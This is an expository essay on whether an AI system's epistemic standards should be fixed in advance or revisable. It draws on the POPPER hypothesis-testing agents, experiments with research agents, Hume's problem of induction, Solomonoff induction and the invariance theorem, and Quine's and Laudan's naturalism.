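# Whether an AI system's epistemic standards can be fixed in advance or must remain revisable

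## What it means for an AI system to have epistemic standards

An epistemic standard is a rule a reasoner uses to judge how much evidence is enough, which hypotheses are worth considering, or whether a method of inquiry is reliable. People learn these standards from teachers, disciplines and experience, and sometimes change them. An AI system that learns about the world needs them too. Its designers could fix them before it starts to learn, or leave them open to revision on the thought that any set of rules will miss something, and that a learner unable to change its rules will never find out what.

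AI research agents have made this old philosophical question practical. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a program named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its conjectures. A user gives POPPER a hypothesis in plain words. One language-model agent (a language model that can take actions such as running code) proposes an experiment that could count against the hypothesis, and a second agent writes and runs the analysis. A formula that the agents do not control then turns each result into a score for the evidence that an effect exists, and multiplies the scores from successive experiments. POPPER accepts the hypothesis only if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the rate of false acceptances that the researchers decided beforehand to tolerate. Huang and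 colleagues set α at 0.1 in their main experiments, so the product had to reach 10. For the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, the first experiment left the product at 0.5, the second raised it to 2.67, the third gave no usable result and the fourth raised it to 30.78.

### Beliefs, methods and standards

The agents in POPPER choose what to test and how, but not how much evidence is enough. This division helps distinguish three levels, which are beliefs, methods and standards. A belief is a claim the system holds, such as the claim about ZAP70. A method is a procedure for arriving at beliefs, such as checking whether the gene's activity rises and falls with that of related genes across human tissues. A standard is a rule for judging whether the method suits the question and whether its output is enough for belief.

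POPPER's standards include both the threshold of 10 and the requirement that each experiment bear on the hypothesis. It uses another language model to check the second by scoring the proposed experiments for relevance. When Huang and colleagues removed that check, false acceptances on one set of immune-gene hypotheses rose from about 8% to 34%, although the threshold had not changed.

Automation has gone further with methods than with standards. Agents now compute significance tests routinely, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, finds no comparable mechanism for deciding whether a test is appropriate, has a fair chance of detecting a real effect, or accounts for the number of tests already run. The line between methods and standards also depends on the question being asked. A biologist may use a statistical test as a method for studying a gene, while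 a statistician may examine the test itself to judge whether it suits the data.

### Three senses of "fixed"

"Fixed" is ambiguous too. An engineer may mean code that the system cannot alter, such as a formula for combining evidence that its agents have no permission to edit. Such a system can still learn a great deal, since a program that only updates probabilities can run the same few lines forever and end up with entirely different beliefs.

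A statistician may call a standard "fixed" if it is a starting assumption that no evidence can change. Such an assumption can persist even when every line of the system can be edited, because nothing the system observes will count as a reason to edit it. People concerned with oversight may call a rule "fixed" if only people outside the system can change it. For example, the researchers who run POPPER can lower α after a string of false acceptances, but the agents cannot.

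In the strict sense, a fixed standard is one that nothing the system learns can change. A revisable standard is one that the system, or people correcting it, can change in response to what the system learns. A rule that only human overseers can change is therefore revisable, so long as they respond to what the system learns. Two people can agree about how POPPER works and still disagree about whether its threshold is fixed.

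### Where the standards sit in a language-model system

A system built on a language model has epistemic standards in several places. The most basic is the training objective. Training adjusts the model to predict text and then, usually, to produce answers that human raters or other models prefer, so the objective favours some ways of handling evidence over others. Training also leaves habits that nobody wrote down. The position paper *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) argues that training texts omit the unwritten know-how of laboratories and the record of failed experiments, and that training on preferences pushes a model's answers towards consensus. If this is right, these habits affect which hypotheses an agent comes up with at all. Developers or users can also set standards through written guidance, which a model may follow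 more or less well, or through tests that run outside the model, like POPPER's threshold.

An experiment in Liu's *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gives some idea of how much these layers can differ. Liu gave four agents simulated monthly investment returns with eight candidate predictors and let them decide whether they had a model that would beat the historical average. In 110 of the samples, there was nothing to predict. Using their own criteria, the agents claimed success in 16% to 44% of those samples, depending on the model. Liu then told three of the agents to claim success only if they would reject the absence of predictability at the 5% level, allowing for everything they had tried. False claims fell to between 0% and 3%, but correct claims fell too. In samples with a weak predictor, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of claiming success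 fell from 74% to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 6%. A conventional regression test, run separately on the same data, gave 8% false positives and detected the weak predictor in 56% of samples.

The agents already had a standard, then, but nobody had chosen it and it was not very stable. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol reached a positive conclusion in 19% of samples when the instructions described success as very unlikely, and in 59% when they mentioned earlier research pointing to a real signal. Liu studied one narrow forecasting problem, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages elsewhere.

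### Hume's problem

The natural way for a designer to defend one of these standards is to point out that it has worked so far. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of a 1748 book, the Scottish philosopher David Hume explained why that defence is harder to make than it looks.

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as concluding that the next loaf of bread will nourish people because bread has done so in the past. Hume asked what reasoning could support this step, and considered two kinds. Demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry, proves only claims whose denial is a contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes and the next loaf is poisonous. Reasoning from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so it is circular to trust experience, and "make it the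 standard of our future judgment", because experience has proved a good guide. Philosophers now use the term rule-circularity for justifying a rule of inference with an argument that uses that rule.

Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* distinguishes two conclusions that are easily confused. The weaker one is that no chain of reasoning leads from the fact that past loaves nourished people to the conclusion that the next loaf will. The stronger one is that nobody has any justification for expecting the next loaf to nourish. The stronger conclusion requires the extra premise that an inference without such reasoning behind it is unjustified, which some philosophers reject. Hume himself did not tell anyone to stop making inductions, which he attributed to custom, a habit of mind that serves people well without an argument to support it.

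The problem applies even to a system whose standard rests on a theorem. Huang and colleagues prove that POPPER will accept a false hypothesis with probability at most α, and the proof is demonstrative in Hume's sense. But it assumes, among other things, that each experiment looks for an effect that could exist only if the hypothesis were true, and that the statistics from each experiment are valid. The expectation that language-model agents will meet those assumptions on the next data set rests largely on induction from earlier ones, where they came close. When Huang and colleagues scrambled their data so that there was nothing to find, the rate of false acceptances was between 8% and 10%.

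### The regress of justification

Hume's difficulty concerns one kind of inference, but a similar difficulty arises for reasons of every kind. Anyone who gives a reason for a belief can be asked for a reason for that reason, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of someone who believes that Fred will die soon because the "lifeline" on Fred's palm is short. Even after measuring the line carefully, the believer still needs grounds for thinking that palm lines have anything to do with length of life.

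On this view, justification requires grounds for the evidence and also grounds for thinking that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. The second requirement extends the regress from beliefs to standards, since many standards are rules about which evidence makes which conclusions probable. This requirement is controversial. Some philosophers say that a belief can be justified without grounds for that link, and that people need those grounds only when they set out to show that the belief is justified.

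Unless one gives up on justification altogether, a chain of reasons either stops, returns to where it started, or goes on forever.

Foundationalists think the chain of reasons stops at basic beliefs, which need no support from other beliefs. Descartes offered the fact of his own existence, and others have offered reports of present experience. Many foundationalists now accept that basic beliefs can be wrong. Critics ask why the chain may stop there and not somewhere else. Infinitists press this objection hardest, because they hold that every reason is open to a further legitimate challenge. Peter Klein revived this minority view in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* traces to Aristotle the objection that a finite mind cannot produce or grasp an infinite set of reasons. Infinitists answer that a person needs only to have a further reason available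 when challenged, not to recite the whole chain.

Most coherentists hold that beliefs support one another as members of a system, and that justification belongs to the system as a whole. Few defend a simple circle in which a belief ends up as a reason for itself, though coherentists are sometimes said to accept circular justification. The usual worries are that two incompatible systems might be equally coherent, and that a coherent system might be disconnected from the world.

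The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge without foundations to a ship that sailors must rebuild on the open sea. They can eventually replace every plank, but they have to stand on some while they replace others. Neurath contrasted this with Descartes's picture of tearing down a building and starting again from the ground. Paul Lorenzen, a later philosopher, objected that one can always jump into the water and build a new raft while swimming. If Neurath's analogy applies to an AI system, the system can revise any standard as long as it uses others to judge the replacement. But the analogy doesn't help determine which standards to trust in the meantime, and the ones the system relies on may be wrong.

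Foundationalism is a view about where justification comes from, and a foundationalist who thinks basic beliefs can be wrong can also let them change. So the contrast between foundations and Neurath's ship only loosely matches the contrast between fixed and revisable standards.

### Bayes' rule and the zero prior

Much of the later argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should shift a reasoner's confidence in a hypothesis. The reasoner starts with a prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. In odds form the rule is:

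P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a researcher gives a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that a certain gene affects a certain disease. The researcher then sees a positive result from a type of experiment that comes out positive 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the new odds are 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. A second, independent positive result brings the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

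Enough evidence can make a claim likely even if its prior probability is one in a million. Seven results in a row that each multiply the odds by 9 raise them by a factor of about 4.8 million, which makes the claim more likely than not. But if the prior is exactly zero, no observation can raise it, because the odds are 0 to 1 and zero times any number is still zero.

A learner considers only the hypotheses in its hypothesis space. Any other hypothesis in effect has zero probability, even if nobody chose to rule it out, and no evidence can raise it. Henderson discusses a rule that Laplace derived for drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back. If every proportion of white balls is equally likely initially, then after w white balls in N draws the probability that the next is white is (w + 1)/(N + 2). After 90 white balls in 100 draws, this is 91/102, or about 0.89. Suppose instead that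 the draws alternate strictly between white and black. A child would soon guess the next colour, but after 100 draws Laplace's rule gives 51/102, exactly one half. It will stay near one half however long the alternation continues, because the hypothesis space includes only proportions of white balls, not patterns in the order of draws. Solomonoff induction, whose prior covers every hypothesis that a program could compute, is the best-known attempt to avoid such gaps.

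Bayes' rule does not solve Hume's problem of induction either, because the assumption that the future resembles the past enters through the prior and the choice of model. Henderson reports that philosophers have largely given up looking for a prior determined by reason alone.

### Significance tests

A significance test doesn't use a prior. The researcher starts with a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and calculates a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the actual data if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is at or below a level chosen beforehand, often 5%, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. That level is the test's false-positive rate, or Type I error rate. If a researcher tests 1,000 genes that have no effect at the 5% level, about 50 will test positive. The share of positive findings that are false can be higher than 5%.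 If the researcher also tests 100 genes that do have an effect and detects half of them, about half of the roughly 100 positive findings will be false. The chance of detecting a real effect is the test's power, and for a given test and amount of data, a stricter level lowers it. Repeated testing raises the false-positive rate above the chosen level unless the procedure corrects for it.

### Where the positions part

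Some writers want designers to fix the standards in advance, typically as one general method of induction with properties the designers can prove. Others want a system that can revise its standards from within, as Neurath's sailors rebuild their ship at sea. Critical rationalists, who follow Popper, would not base the system on induction at all, because they think knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism.

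These positions differ on four questions. The first is mathematical and concerns what a fixed method provably cannot learn, however much data it receives. The second is philosophical and concerns whether consciousness, and philosophy itself, are beyond the reach of inductive methods. The third is more practical and concerns how fixed statistical tests affect scientific discovery. The fourth is how a system could reason about its own methods well enough to improve them, given that it has only those methods to reason with.

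## The case for fixing the standards in advance

A designer who fixes a system's standards before it starts to learn risks permanently excluding the truth from its hypothesis space. The most ambitious advocates of fixed standards reply that a single rule can be general enough to cover everything a program could compute. Such a rule would not need revising, because it could already learn any better way of learning.

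### Carnap's inductive logic

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap began the modern version of this project. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he treated the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis as a matter of logic. Given an exact language for describing the world, the degree of support should follow from the statements of the evidence and the hypothesis alone, much as the validity of a deduction follows from its premises and conclusion. Two scientists with the same evidence could then settle a disagreement by calculating.

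Carnap set out a whole family of rules in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952). Suppose that each observation is one of k kinds, and that n_i of the first n observations were of kind i. The probability that the next one is of kind i is then:

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

The number λ controls how slowly the reasoner moves from an even spread of probabilities towards the observed frequencies. With two kinds and λ = 2, this is Laplace's rule. After 90 white balls in 100 draws, the probability that the next ball is white is 0.89 with λ = 2 and 0.63 with λ = 200. Logic alone does not determine λ, so the designer still has to choose it.

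Like Laplace's rule, every rule in this family misses patterns in the order of the draws. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a more general objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who proved in 1963 that no program can learn every pattern that a program can produce.

### Solomonoff induction

A year after Putnam's proof, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule that covers all of those patterns but cannot be computed exactly. His advocates think it supplies a prior determined by reason alone, which most philosophers have stopped looking for. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) even suggest that it solves the problem of formalising the best possible inductive inference.

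The construction first turns every learning problem into one of predicting the next item in a sequence. Arbital's dialogue *Solomonoff induction* uses the example of a robot with a camera. Each frame is a string of bits (ones and zeros), so asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow becomes asking which bits are likely to come next.

A hypothesis is then a program that takes the bits so far and returns a probability that the next bit is 1. Laplace's rule is a short such program. Another always returns one half, which amounts to the hypothesis that the bits are flips of a fair coin. A much longer one might simulate the physics of the robot's surroundings.

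Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight, so the rule gives simpler hypotheses more weight without excluding complicated ones. The weight is also the chance of writing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. To keep the total weight from exceeding 1, no program may be the beginning of another. Without this restriction, the three programs 0, 1 and 01 would have a total weight of 1.25.

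The probability of a whole sequence x is the weighted sum over all programs:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) × p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that program p assigns to x, the product of its probabilities for the successive bits. To predict the next bit, the learner compares M for x followed by 1 with M for x followed by 0. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, since programs that assigned high probabilities to the actual bits come to make up most of the sum.

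Suppose only two programs matter. A 5-bit program treats the bits as fair coin flips, and a 12-bit program predicts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on with certainty. The coin program starts with 128 times the weight of the alternating program. If the bits do alternate, the coin program's relative weight halves with each bit, so the two are level after seven bits, and the mixture gives the correct next bit a probability of 0.75. After 17 bits, the alternating program is ahead by 1,024 to 1, and the probability given to the correct next bit is above 0.999.

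Rathmanner and Hutter point out that Solomonoff's prior also settles what to do when a scientist thinks of a new hypothesis after seeing the data, a case for which ordinary Bayesian updating has no rule. The prior already gave the hypothesis a weight before the data came in, so the scientist only needs to work out how the earlier evidence changes that weight. A hypothesis that fits the data by listing them one by one needs a long program, so its low initial weight cancels the advantage of its perfect fit.

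### Dominance and the error bound

M is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. Let μ be any process that a program can compute, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Then for every sequence x:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x)

This is the dominance property, which *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states with the same constant. The mixture gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives them, however much data there is.

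Log loss, a common score for predictors, adds one bit when the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, two bits for a quarter, and so on. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the mixture's total log loss never exceeds that of μ by more than K bits. This holds for any sequence, including one that no program could generate. Sterkenburg compares the result to an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted Hume's point that nobody can prove induction will succeed but hoped to prove that it succeeds if any method does. The comparison is imperfect because the mixture is not itself a method that anyone could program.

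If μ is the true source of the data, dominance also limits how far the mixture's probabilities can be from the true ones. At each step, take the difference between the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 and the true probability, and square it. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) gives the resulting bound, which for a shortest program of K bits comes to:

expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

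Rathmanner and Hutter give a figure twice as large, K ln 2, because they add up the squared errors for both possible values of the next bit.

If K is 100, the total squared error is at most about 35, no matter how much data there is. Over a million predictions, the average squared error is at most 0.000035. Fewer than 140 predictions are expected to be off by at least 0.5, and fewer than 3,500 by at least 0.1. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

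However, the bound applies only to the sum of the errors, so a large error can still come late. Confidence also doesn't always rise steadily with the evidence. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, the mixture gives a zero only a tiny probability after a long run of ones, but that probability is slightly higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because "ones until the millionth bit" is a simpler rule than one that stops at an arbitrary number.

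The bound also applies to probabilities, not to the number of wrong guesses. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that Solomonoff's original result did not limit wrong guesses satisfactorily, and derives separate bounds for them. For a realistic environment, K might be millions or billions of bits, and there is no general procedure for finding it.

Finally, the bound assumes that the true source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter think this is a very weak assumption, because every physical system we know of seems to satisfy it. Sterkenburg thinks it is still an inductive assumption, and hard to evaluate.

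### The choice of programming language

These lengths depend on a programming language, or more exactly on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The designer's choice of machine affects which hypotheses count as simple. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the reverse is true. After a run of zeros, a learner using the natural machine predicts another zero, while a learner using the gruesome machine may predict a one. Unless the designer has a reason to prefer the natural machine, Solomonoff's rule gives no reason to expect another zero.

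The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running an interpreter, a program that translates from one language to the other. If the interpreter is c bits long, a hypothesis that takes K bits in the old language takes at most K + c bits in the new one. Changing the language therefore adds at most (ln 2 / 2) × c to the error bound, however much data arrives.

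This is less reassuring the larger c is. A 1,000-bit interpreter adds about 350 to the bound, and a million-bit interpreter adds about 350,000. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* states that the constant is of reasonable size for reasonable machines, but the theorem doesn't define a reasonable machine. In general, c has no upper limit. Sterkenburg notes that the ratio between the probabilities two such priors give any particular sequence "can be literally anything", depending on the choice of machines.

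Arbital's dialogue works through an attempt to rig the choice of programming language. In one hypothetical language, the program "the next bit is 1 with 99% probability" can be written in a single bit, while Laplace's rule takes 200 bits. If about half the observed bits are zeros, the favoured program loses a little more than two bits of relative weight per observation, so Laplace's rule outweighs it in fewer than 100 observations, or less than two seconds at 60 observations a second. Even if every good alternative took two billion bits, the favoured program would be outweighed within the first year. But if the alternatives took 10^100 bits, its false prediction would keep the greater weight for longer than any system could run.

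If a designer tries to rule out such languages by accepting only those with a short interpreter on some standard machine, the problem just moves to the choice of that machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes. Another reply is that different Solomonoff priors converge on the same predictions given enough data. This is true with probability 1 if the data come from a computable source, but Sterkenburg points out that for any two of these priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

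The reply is weaker still for a system that acts on its predictions. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky or malicious choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and they know of no invariance theorem for it. Agents are plausibly more vulnerable than passive predictors because a passive predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, while an agent that wrongly believes an action is disastrous may never try it and so never correct the belief.

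So the choice of language matters, and evidence corrects it only up to a point. The case for fixed standards can still hold if designers can recognise a sensible language, but the theorem doesn't identify one.

### The mixture contains every method

The enthusiast in Arbital's dialogue argues that a system doesn't need to be free to replace Solomonoff induction with a better method, because any better method that can be programmed is already in the mixture. For example, he says that one of the programs is an exact simulation of the mathematician Terence Tao. If Tao would predict a sequence better than the rest of the mixture does, that program gains weight with every bit until the mixture predicts about as well as Tao would.

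The dominance property quantifies the delay. Arbital allows roughly 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits, for the inborn instructions that wire up a human brain. A program of that length can beat the mixture by at most 600 million bits of log loss in total. Each time the mixture gives the actual outcome half the probability that the program gave it, that adds one bit to the program's lead.

Programs can also change their own standards. One might at first require strong evidence for a new pattern, then relax that requirement after missing too many patterns. Another might drop Laplace's rule and start looking for patterns in the order of the bits. If such changes improve predictions, the programs that make them gain weight, so a system with one fixed top-level rule can come to behave like a learner that revises all its other standards. Fixed standards therefore need not make a system rigid. This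 is also why the strongest version of the position doesn't call for fixing a 5% significance level, or any other rule that a working scientist would recognise.

The sceptic in the dialogue reasonably objects that Solomonoff induction might promote programs that reason well without itself being a full account of good reasoning. Similarly, natural selection produced human intelligence, but a theory of natural selection doesn't explain how intelligence works, because the intelligence is in what selection produced. The enthusiast concedes this and claims only that Solomonoff induction can build up to good reasoning from a simple start.

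The concession matters because the outer rule rewards a method only for giving high probability to the next bit. A method that is better at explaining, or at showing that a question is confused, gains weight only to the extent that this improves its predictions. The argument therefore works best for people who already think predictive success is the right final standard.

### Revision needs a rule for revising

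Some defenders of fixed standards make an argument that does not depend on Solomonoff's prior. Suppose POPPER's designers let it raise its own threshold after too many false acceptances. POPPER would then need a rule for deciding which acceptances were false and how many are too many. If it could change that rule too, it would need another rule for revising it. A finite program cannot contain an endless series of rules, so it seems that one has to stay as the designers wrote it.

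People who favour revision can reply that standards may support one another in a circle. But even if circular support is unacceptable, the argument for fixed standards has a gap. It shows that some rule must be in force whenever the system makes a revision, but not that the same rule must be in force every time. A parliament always needs some procedure for changing its procedures, yet over a century it might replace all of them, including that one.

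A defender of fixed standards could make the safer claim that a program's starting code and its data together determine everything the program will do, including any changes it makes to itself. Even a program that rewrites all of its rules therefore carries out one fixed function from data to conclusions. That is true, at least if the program uses no outside source of randomness, but by this definition every revisable system counts as fixed, even one that might have no fixed standards in the strict sense.

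More modestly, the argument shows that some apparent revisions are really updates. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a reasoner who expects an urn to hold equal numbers of black and white balls and then draws ten black balls in a row. We can describe the reasoner as having updated on the ten draws or as starting again with a new prior that favours black, and both descriptions lead to the same predictions. Similarly, when someone says that a system has learned to use different priors, the system may have been following a more basic rule all along.

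### "You only need faith in two things"

If something has to stay fixed, a designer would presumably want to fix as little as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI safety, proposed two assumptions in an essay called "You only need faith in two things". One is that "induction works" has a prior probability that isn't vanishingly small. The other is that a single large ordinal is well-ordered. Yudkowsky thinks everything else worth believing follows from these two, together with what we observe.

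The first condition is surprisingly easy to meet. A reasoner might be almost certain that the world is a series of fair coin flips, in which the past is no guide to the future, and give Solomonoff induction a probability of only 2^(−1,000,000). If the reasoner then sees only ones, each bit halves the probability of the coin hypothesis relative to the alternative, so after a little more than a million bits the reasoner comes to favour induction. The camera in Arbital's example would supply that much data almost immediately. The reasoner fails to reach induction only if its initial probability is too small for the available data to overcome.

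Yudkowsky argues that this is not circular in Hume's sense. The reasoner never argues that induction will keep working because it has worked so far. Bayes' rule follows from the axioms of probability, and Solomonoff's prior already includes the expectation that patterns will continue. Hume's question then becomes why anyone should start with that prior, and Yudkowsky answers that they need only give it a small chance.

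Arbital's dialogue makes the same argument to defend a sensible choice of programming language. Someone who insists on a bizarre language doesn't have to believe at the outset that simple physical machines are good at predicting our universe. They only have to give that idea a probability above 2^(−1,000,000) for the evidence to convince them.

One critic objected that evidence does not count against some rivals to induction. Suppose someone starts out 99% sure that the sun will rise every day until a particular date and then stop. Every sunrise before that date is equally likely on this hypothesis and the ordinary one, so the odds between them don't change until then. Yudkowsky replied that this person will still predict correctly on almost every day, and so will make few mistakes. That seems right, but a single mistake can do great harm. A person who is sure that the world will end in 2050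 might spend decades preparing for it. Yudkowsky accepted that if the harm from mistakes matters, the prior must also avoid certain especially harmful ones. For an AI system that acts, then, the first item on the list must include considerably more requirements than it appears to.

The second item concerns whether mathematics can be trusted. Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes the first infinite ordinal, then that ordinal plus one, and so on. An ordering is well-ordered if stepping down through it always ends after finitely many steps. Mathematicians can prove that a system of axioms never leads to a contradiction if they assume that a certain large ordinal is well-ordered. Gerhard Gentzen did this for ordinary arithmetic in 1936. Stronger systems need larger ordinals, and trusting that a large ordinal is well-ordered means trusting that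 all the smaller ones are too. No general procedure can tell which systems are free of contradiction, so at some point a reasoner has to take one on trust.

The list leaves out other things the reasoner relies on, such as the rules of logic, Bayes' rule, and the accuracy of its own memory and calculations. The first two belong on the designer's list even if Yudkowsky treats them as rules the reasoner follows rather than claims it believes, because the question here is which rules a designer has to fix. Yudkowsky hoped to shorten the list further. For example, a reasoner might gain confidence in the standard axioms of mathematics as they pass tests they could have failed, much as a scientist gains confidence in a theory.

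### Inspecting the rule before it runs

Fixed standards also have a practical advantage, since people can study them before they switch the system on. Arbital's dialogue draws a comparison with chess. In the 1830s, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by working through every possible sequence of moves. Computers needed another 47 years and many new ideas to beat the world champion, but Shannon already understood the problem in a way Poe had not. Solomonoff's formula might similarly help people understand the problem of learning, even though nobody can run it.

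An exact rule can also settle arguments about what a standard means. Some people once objected that distant galaxies would violate Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, because they would add so many stars to the universe. If simplicity means a short program, the objection fails, since the same few laws can describe one star or a hundred billion. An exact rule makes rigged standards easier to spot too, because someone who wants the prior to favour a pet theory has to propose a strange programming language, which others can examine.

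Leike and Hutter's work on AIXI is probably the best evidence for this argument. They proved that a bad choice of universal Turing machine could make the agent misbehave, so no one had to build the agent to discover the problem. If a system could rewrite its own standards, designers would have to anticipate every standard it might adopt or prove something about all of them at once.

People can misjudge what a rule implies even when it is explicit and they can inspect it. In the dialogue, the enthusiast claims that Solomonoff induction makes divine intervention a far worse explanation of rainbows than the behaviour of light in raindrops, because a program for an entire mind would be very long. The sceptic replies that a learner that already has a program for human minds could reuse most of it, so one more mind would add little to the program's length. The enthusiast has to withdraw much of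 his claim, even though the rule is only two lines long and he knows it well.

Results about the formula are also hard to apply to a real system. Any program that approximates Solomonoff induction loses the guarantee that it will learn every computable pattern, and Sterkenburg argues that the theory gives little guidance about which approximations are better. Designers can inspect and run simpler fixed rules, such as POPPER's formula for combining evidence, but those rules cover much less and leave the agents, or people, to decide which hypotheses to test.

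## The case for standards that can be revised from within

People who favour revisable standards think a system has to learn which hypotheses to test and how to test them, and that what it learns may count against any rule it started with. Like sailors rebuilding Neurath's ship at sea, the system could not replace all its standards at once, but none would be permanently exempt from revision.

### No statement is immune to revision

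Carnap's inductive logic needed a sharp line between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements that depend on how the world is. If claims about how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis are true because of what their words mean, no observation can count against them. The philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), denied that anyone had drawn this line. He described knowledge as a single fabric that touches experience only at its edges.

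Quine argued that a single statement rarely predicts anything by itself. If POPPER's agents look for an effect of the gene ZAP70 and find none, the hypothesis may be false, but someone may instead have mislabelled the tissue samples, the analysis code may have a bug, or the statistical test may not suit the data. The result alone does not show which of these is the problem.

The beliefs tested together include the laws of logic, because people need them to derive the prediction from the hypothesis. Quine concluded that "no statement is immune to revision". His example was the law of the excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true. Some people had proposed giving it up to simplify quantum mechanics, and Quine saw no difference in principle between that proposal and Kepler's replacement of Ptolemy's astronomy.

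In practice, people make the revision that least disturbs the rest of their beliefs. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, then walks down it and sees none, will give up that belief rather than a law of logic. Similarly, POPPER's designers would look for a bug before giving up probability theory. On this view, even the most general standards can be revised, but they look fixed because people would change them last.

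A system that can revise any of its standards to correct a mistake can also use that freedom to protect one. Quine held that people can keep any statement, whatever happens, if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere, for example by claiming to have hallucinated. He advised preferring simple theories, small changes and success in predicting experience, but he gave no formula for weighing these against each other. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan counted Quine among those who grant that science has rules but doubt that the rules do much to narrow the choice of theories.

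### Using science to study science

Revising a standard because of what one has learned seems circular in the way Hume objected to, since the learning relied on standards too. Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, replied that this circularity matters only to people who hope to derive science from something more certain than science. He thought such a derivation was hopeless, and that philosophers had got no further than Hume in justifying claims about the future.

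The remaining task is to understand how people get from evidence to theory. Light falls on a person's retinas in two dimensions, and the person ends up with a theory of a three-dimensional world and its history. Quine proposed that psychologists study this process like any other natural phenomenon, using whatever science they have. The psychologists are in the same position as the people they study, because their science is also a theory built from meager input. Quine called this "reciprocal containment", since the theory of knowledge is part of science and also has to explain science. He compared this to Neurath's ship.

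Critics, including the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, objected that a description of how people form beliefs leaves out which beliefs they ought to form. Psychologists might find that people see patterns in random noise, but that finding alone doesn't establish that doing so is a mistake. Quine answered that the study of how people ought to reason becomes a branch of engineering, concerned with what works for predicting experience. This is a reasonable answer for anyone who has already chosen prediction as the goal, but it doesn't help someone decide whether prediction is the right goal, or the only one.

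### Laudan's model of mutual correction

Laudan tried to bring aims into the process as well. In *Science and Values* (1984), he started from a picture of science that he attributed to the historian Thomas Kuhn. In this picture, scientists settle disagreements about facts by appealing to shared methods, and disagreements about methods by appealing to shared aims. If they disagree about aims, they have nothing further to appeal to, and the choice becomes a matter of taste.

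Laudan replaced this hierarchy with a net-like model, which he called reticulated. Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, explains that Laudan first rewrote rules of method as conditional advice. Popper told scientists to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which are additions made only to rescue a theory from a failed prediction. Laudan said scientists should avoid them *if* they want theories that run a high risk of being refuted. Whether the advice is good then becomes a factual question, which scientists can investigate like any other claim about what leads to what.

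Scientists can use theories, methods and aims to correct one another. They use methods to choose between theories, but a new theory may show that a method is unreliable. They use aims to justify methods, but their theories and methods may show that an aim is out of reach. For example, nobody can check a universal law throughout an immense cosmos, so scientists who want certainty about such laws have a reason to aim for less than certainty, and then to accept methods that can provide it. At each step, they question one of the three while holding one or both of the others fixed.

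Judging methods by how well they serve an aim would not be much use if any aim were acceptable. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, imagines a creationist whose central aim is to find theories that agree with a literal reading of the Torah. Given that aim, careful translation of the text is a sound scientific method and modern geology is not science. To rule out such aims, Laudan required that aims be achievable, that they be consistent with one another, and that they let scientists still recognise much of the best existing work as science.

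Laudan was strict in requiring that aims be achievable. He rejected aims that the laws of nature rule out, aims too vague for their supporters to define, and aims that nobody could recognise as achieved. He thought truth was an aim of the last kind. Cíntora objects that pursuing an unreachable aim can be rational if people can get closer to it. The objection seems right. For example, a predictor cannot bring its log loss to zero in a world that contains any chance, but it can measure whether one method brings the loss closer to zero than another.

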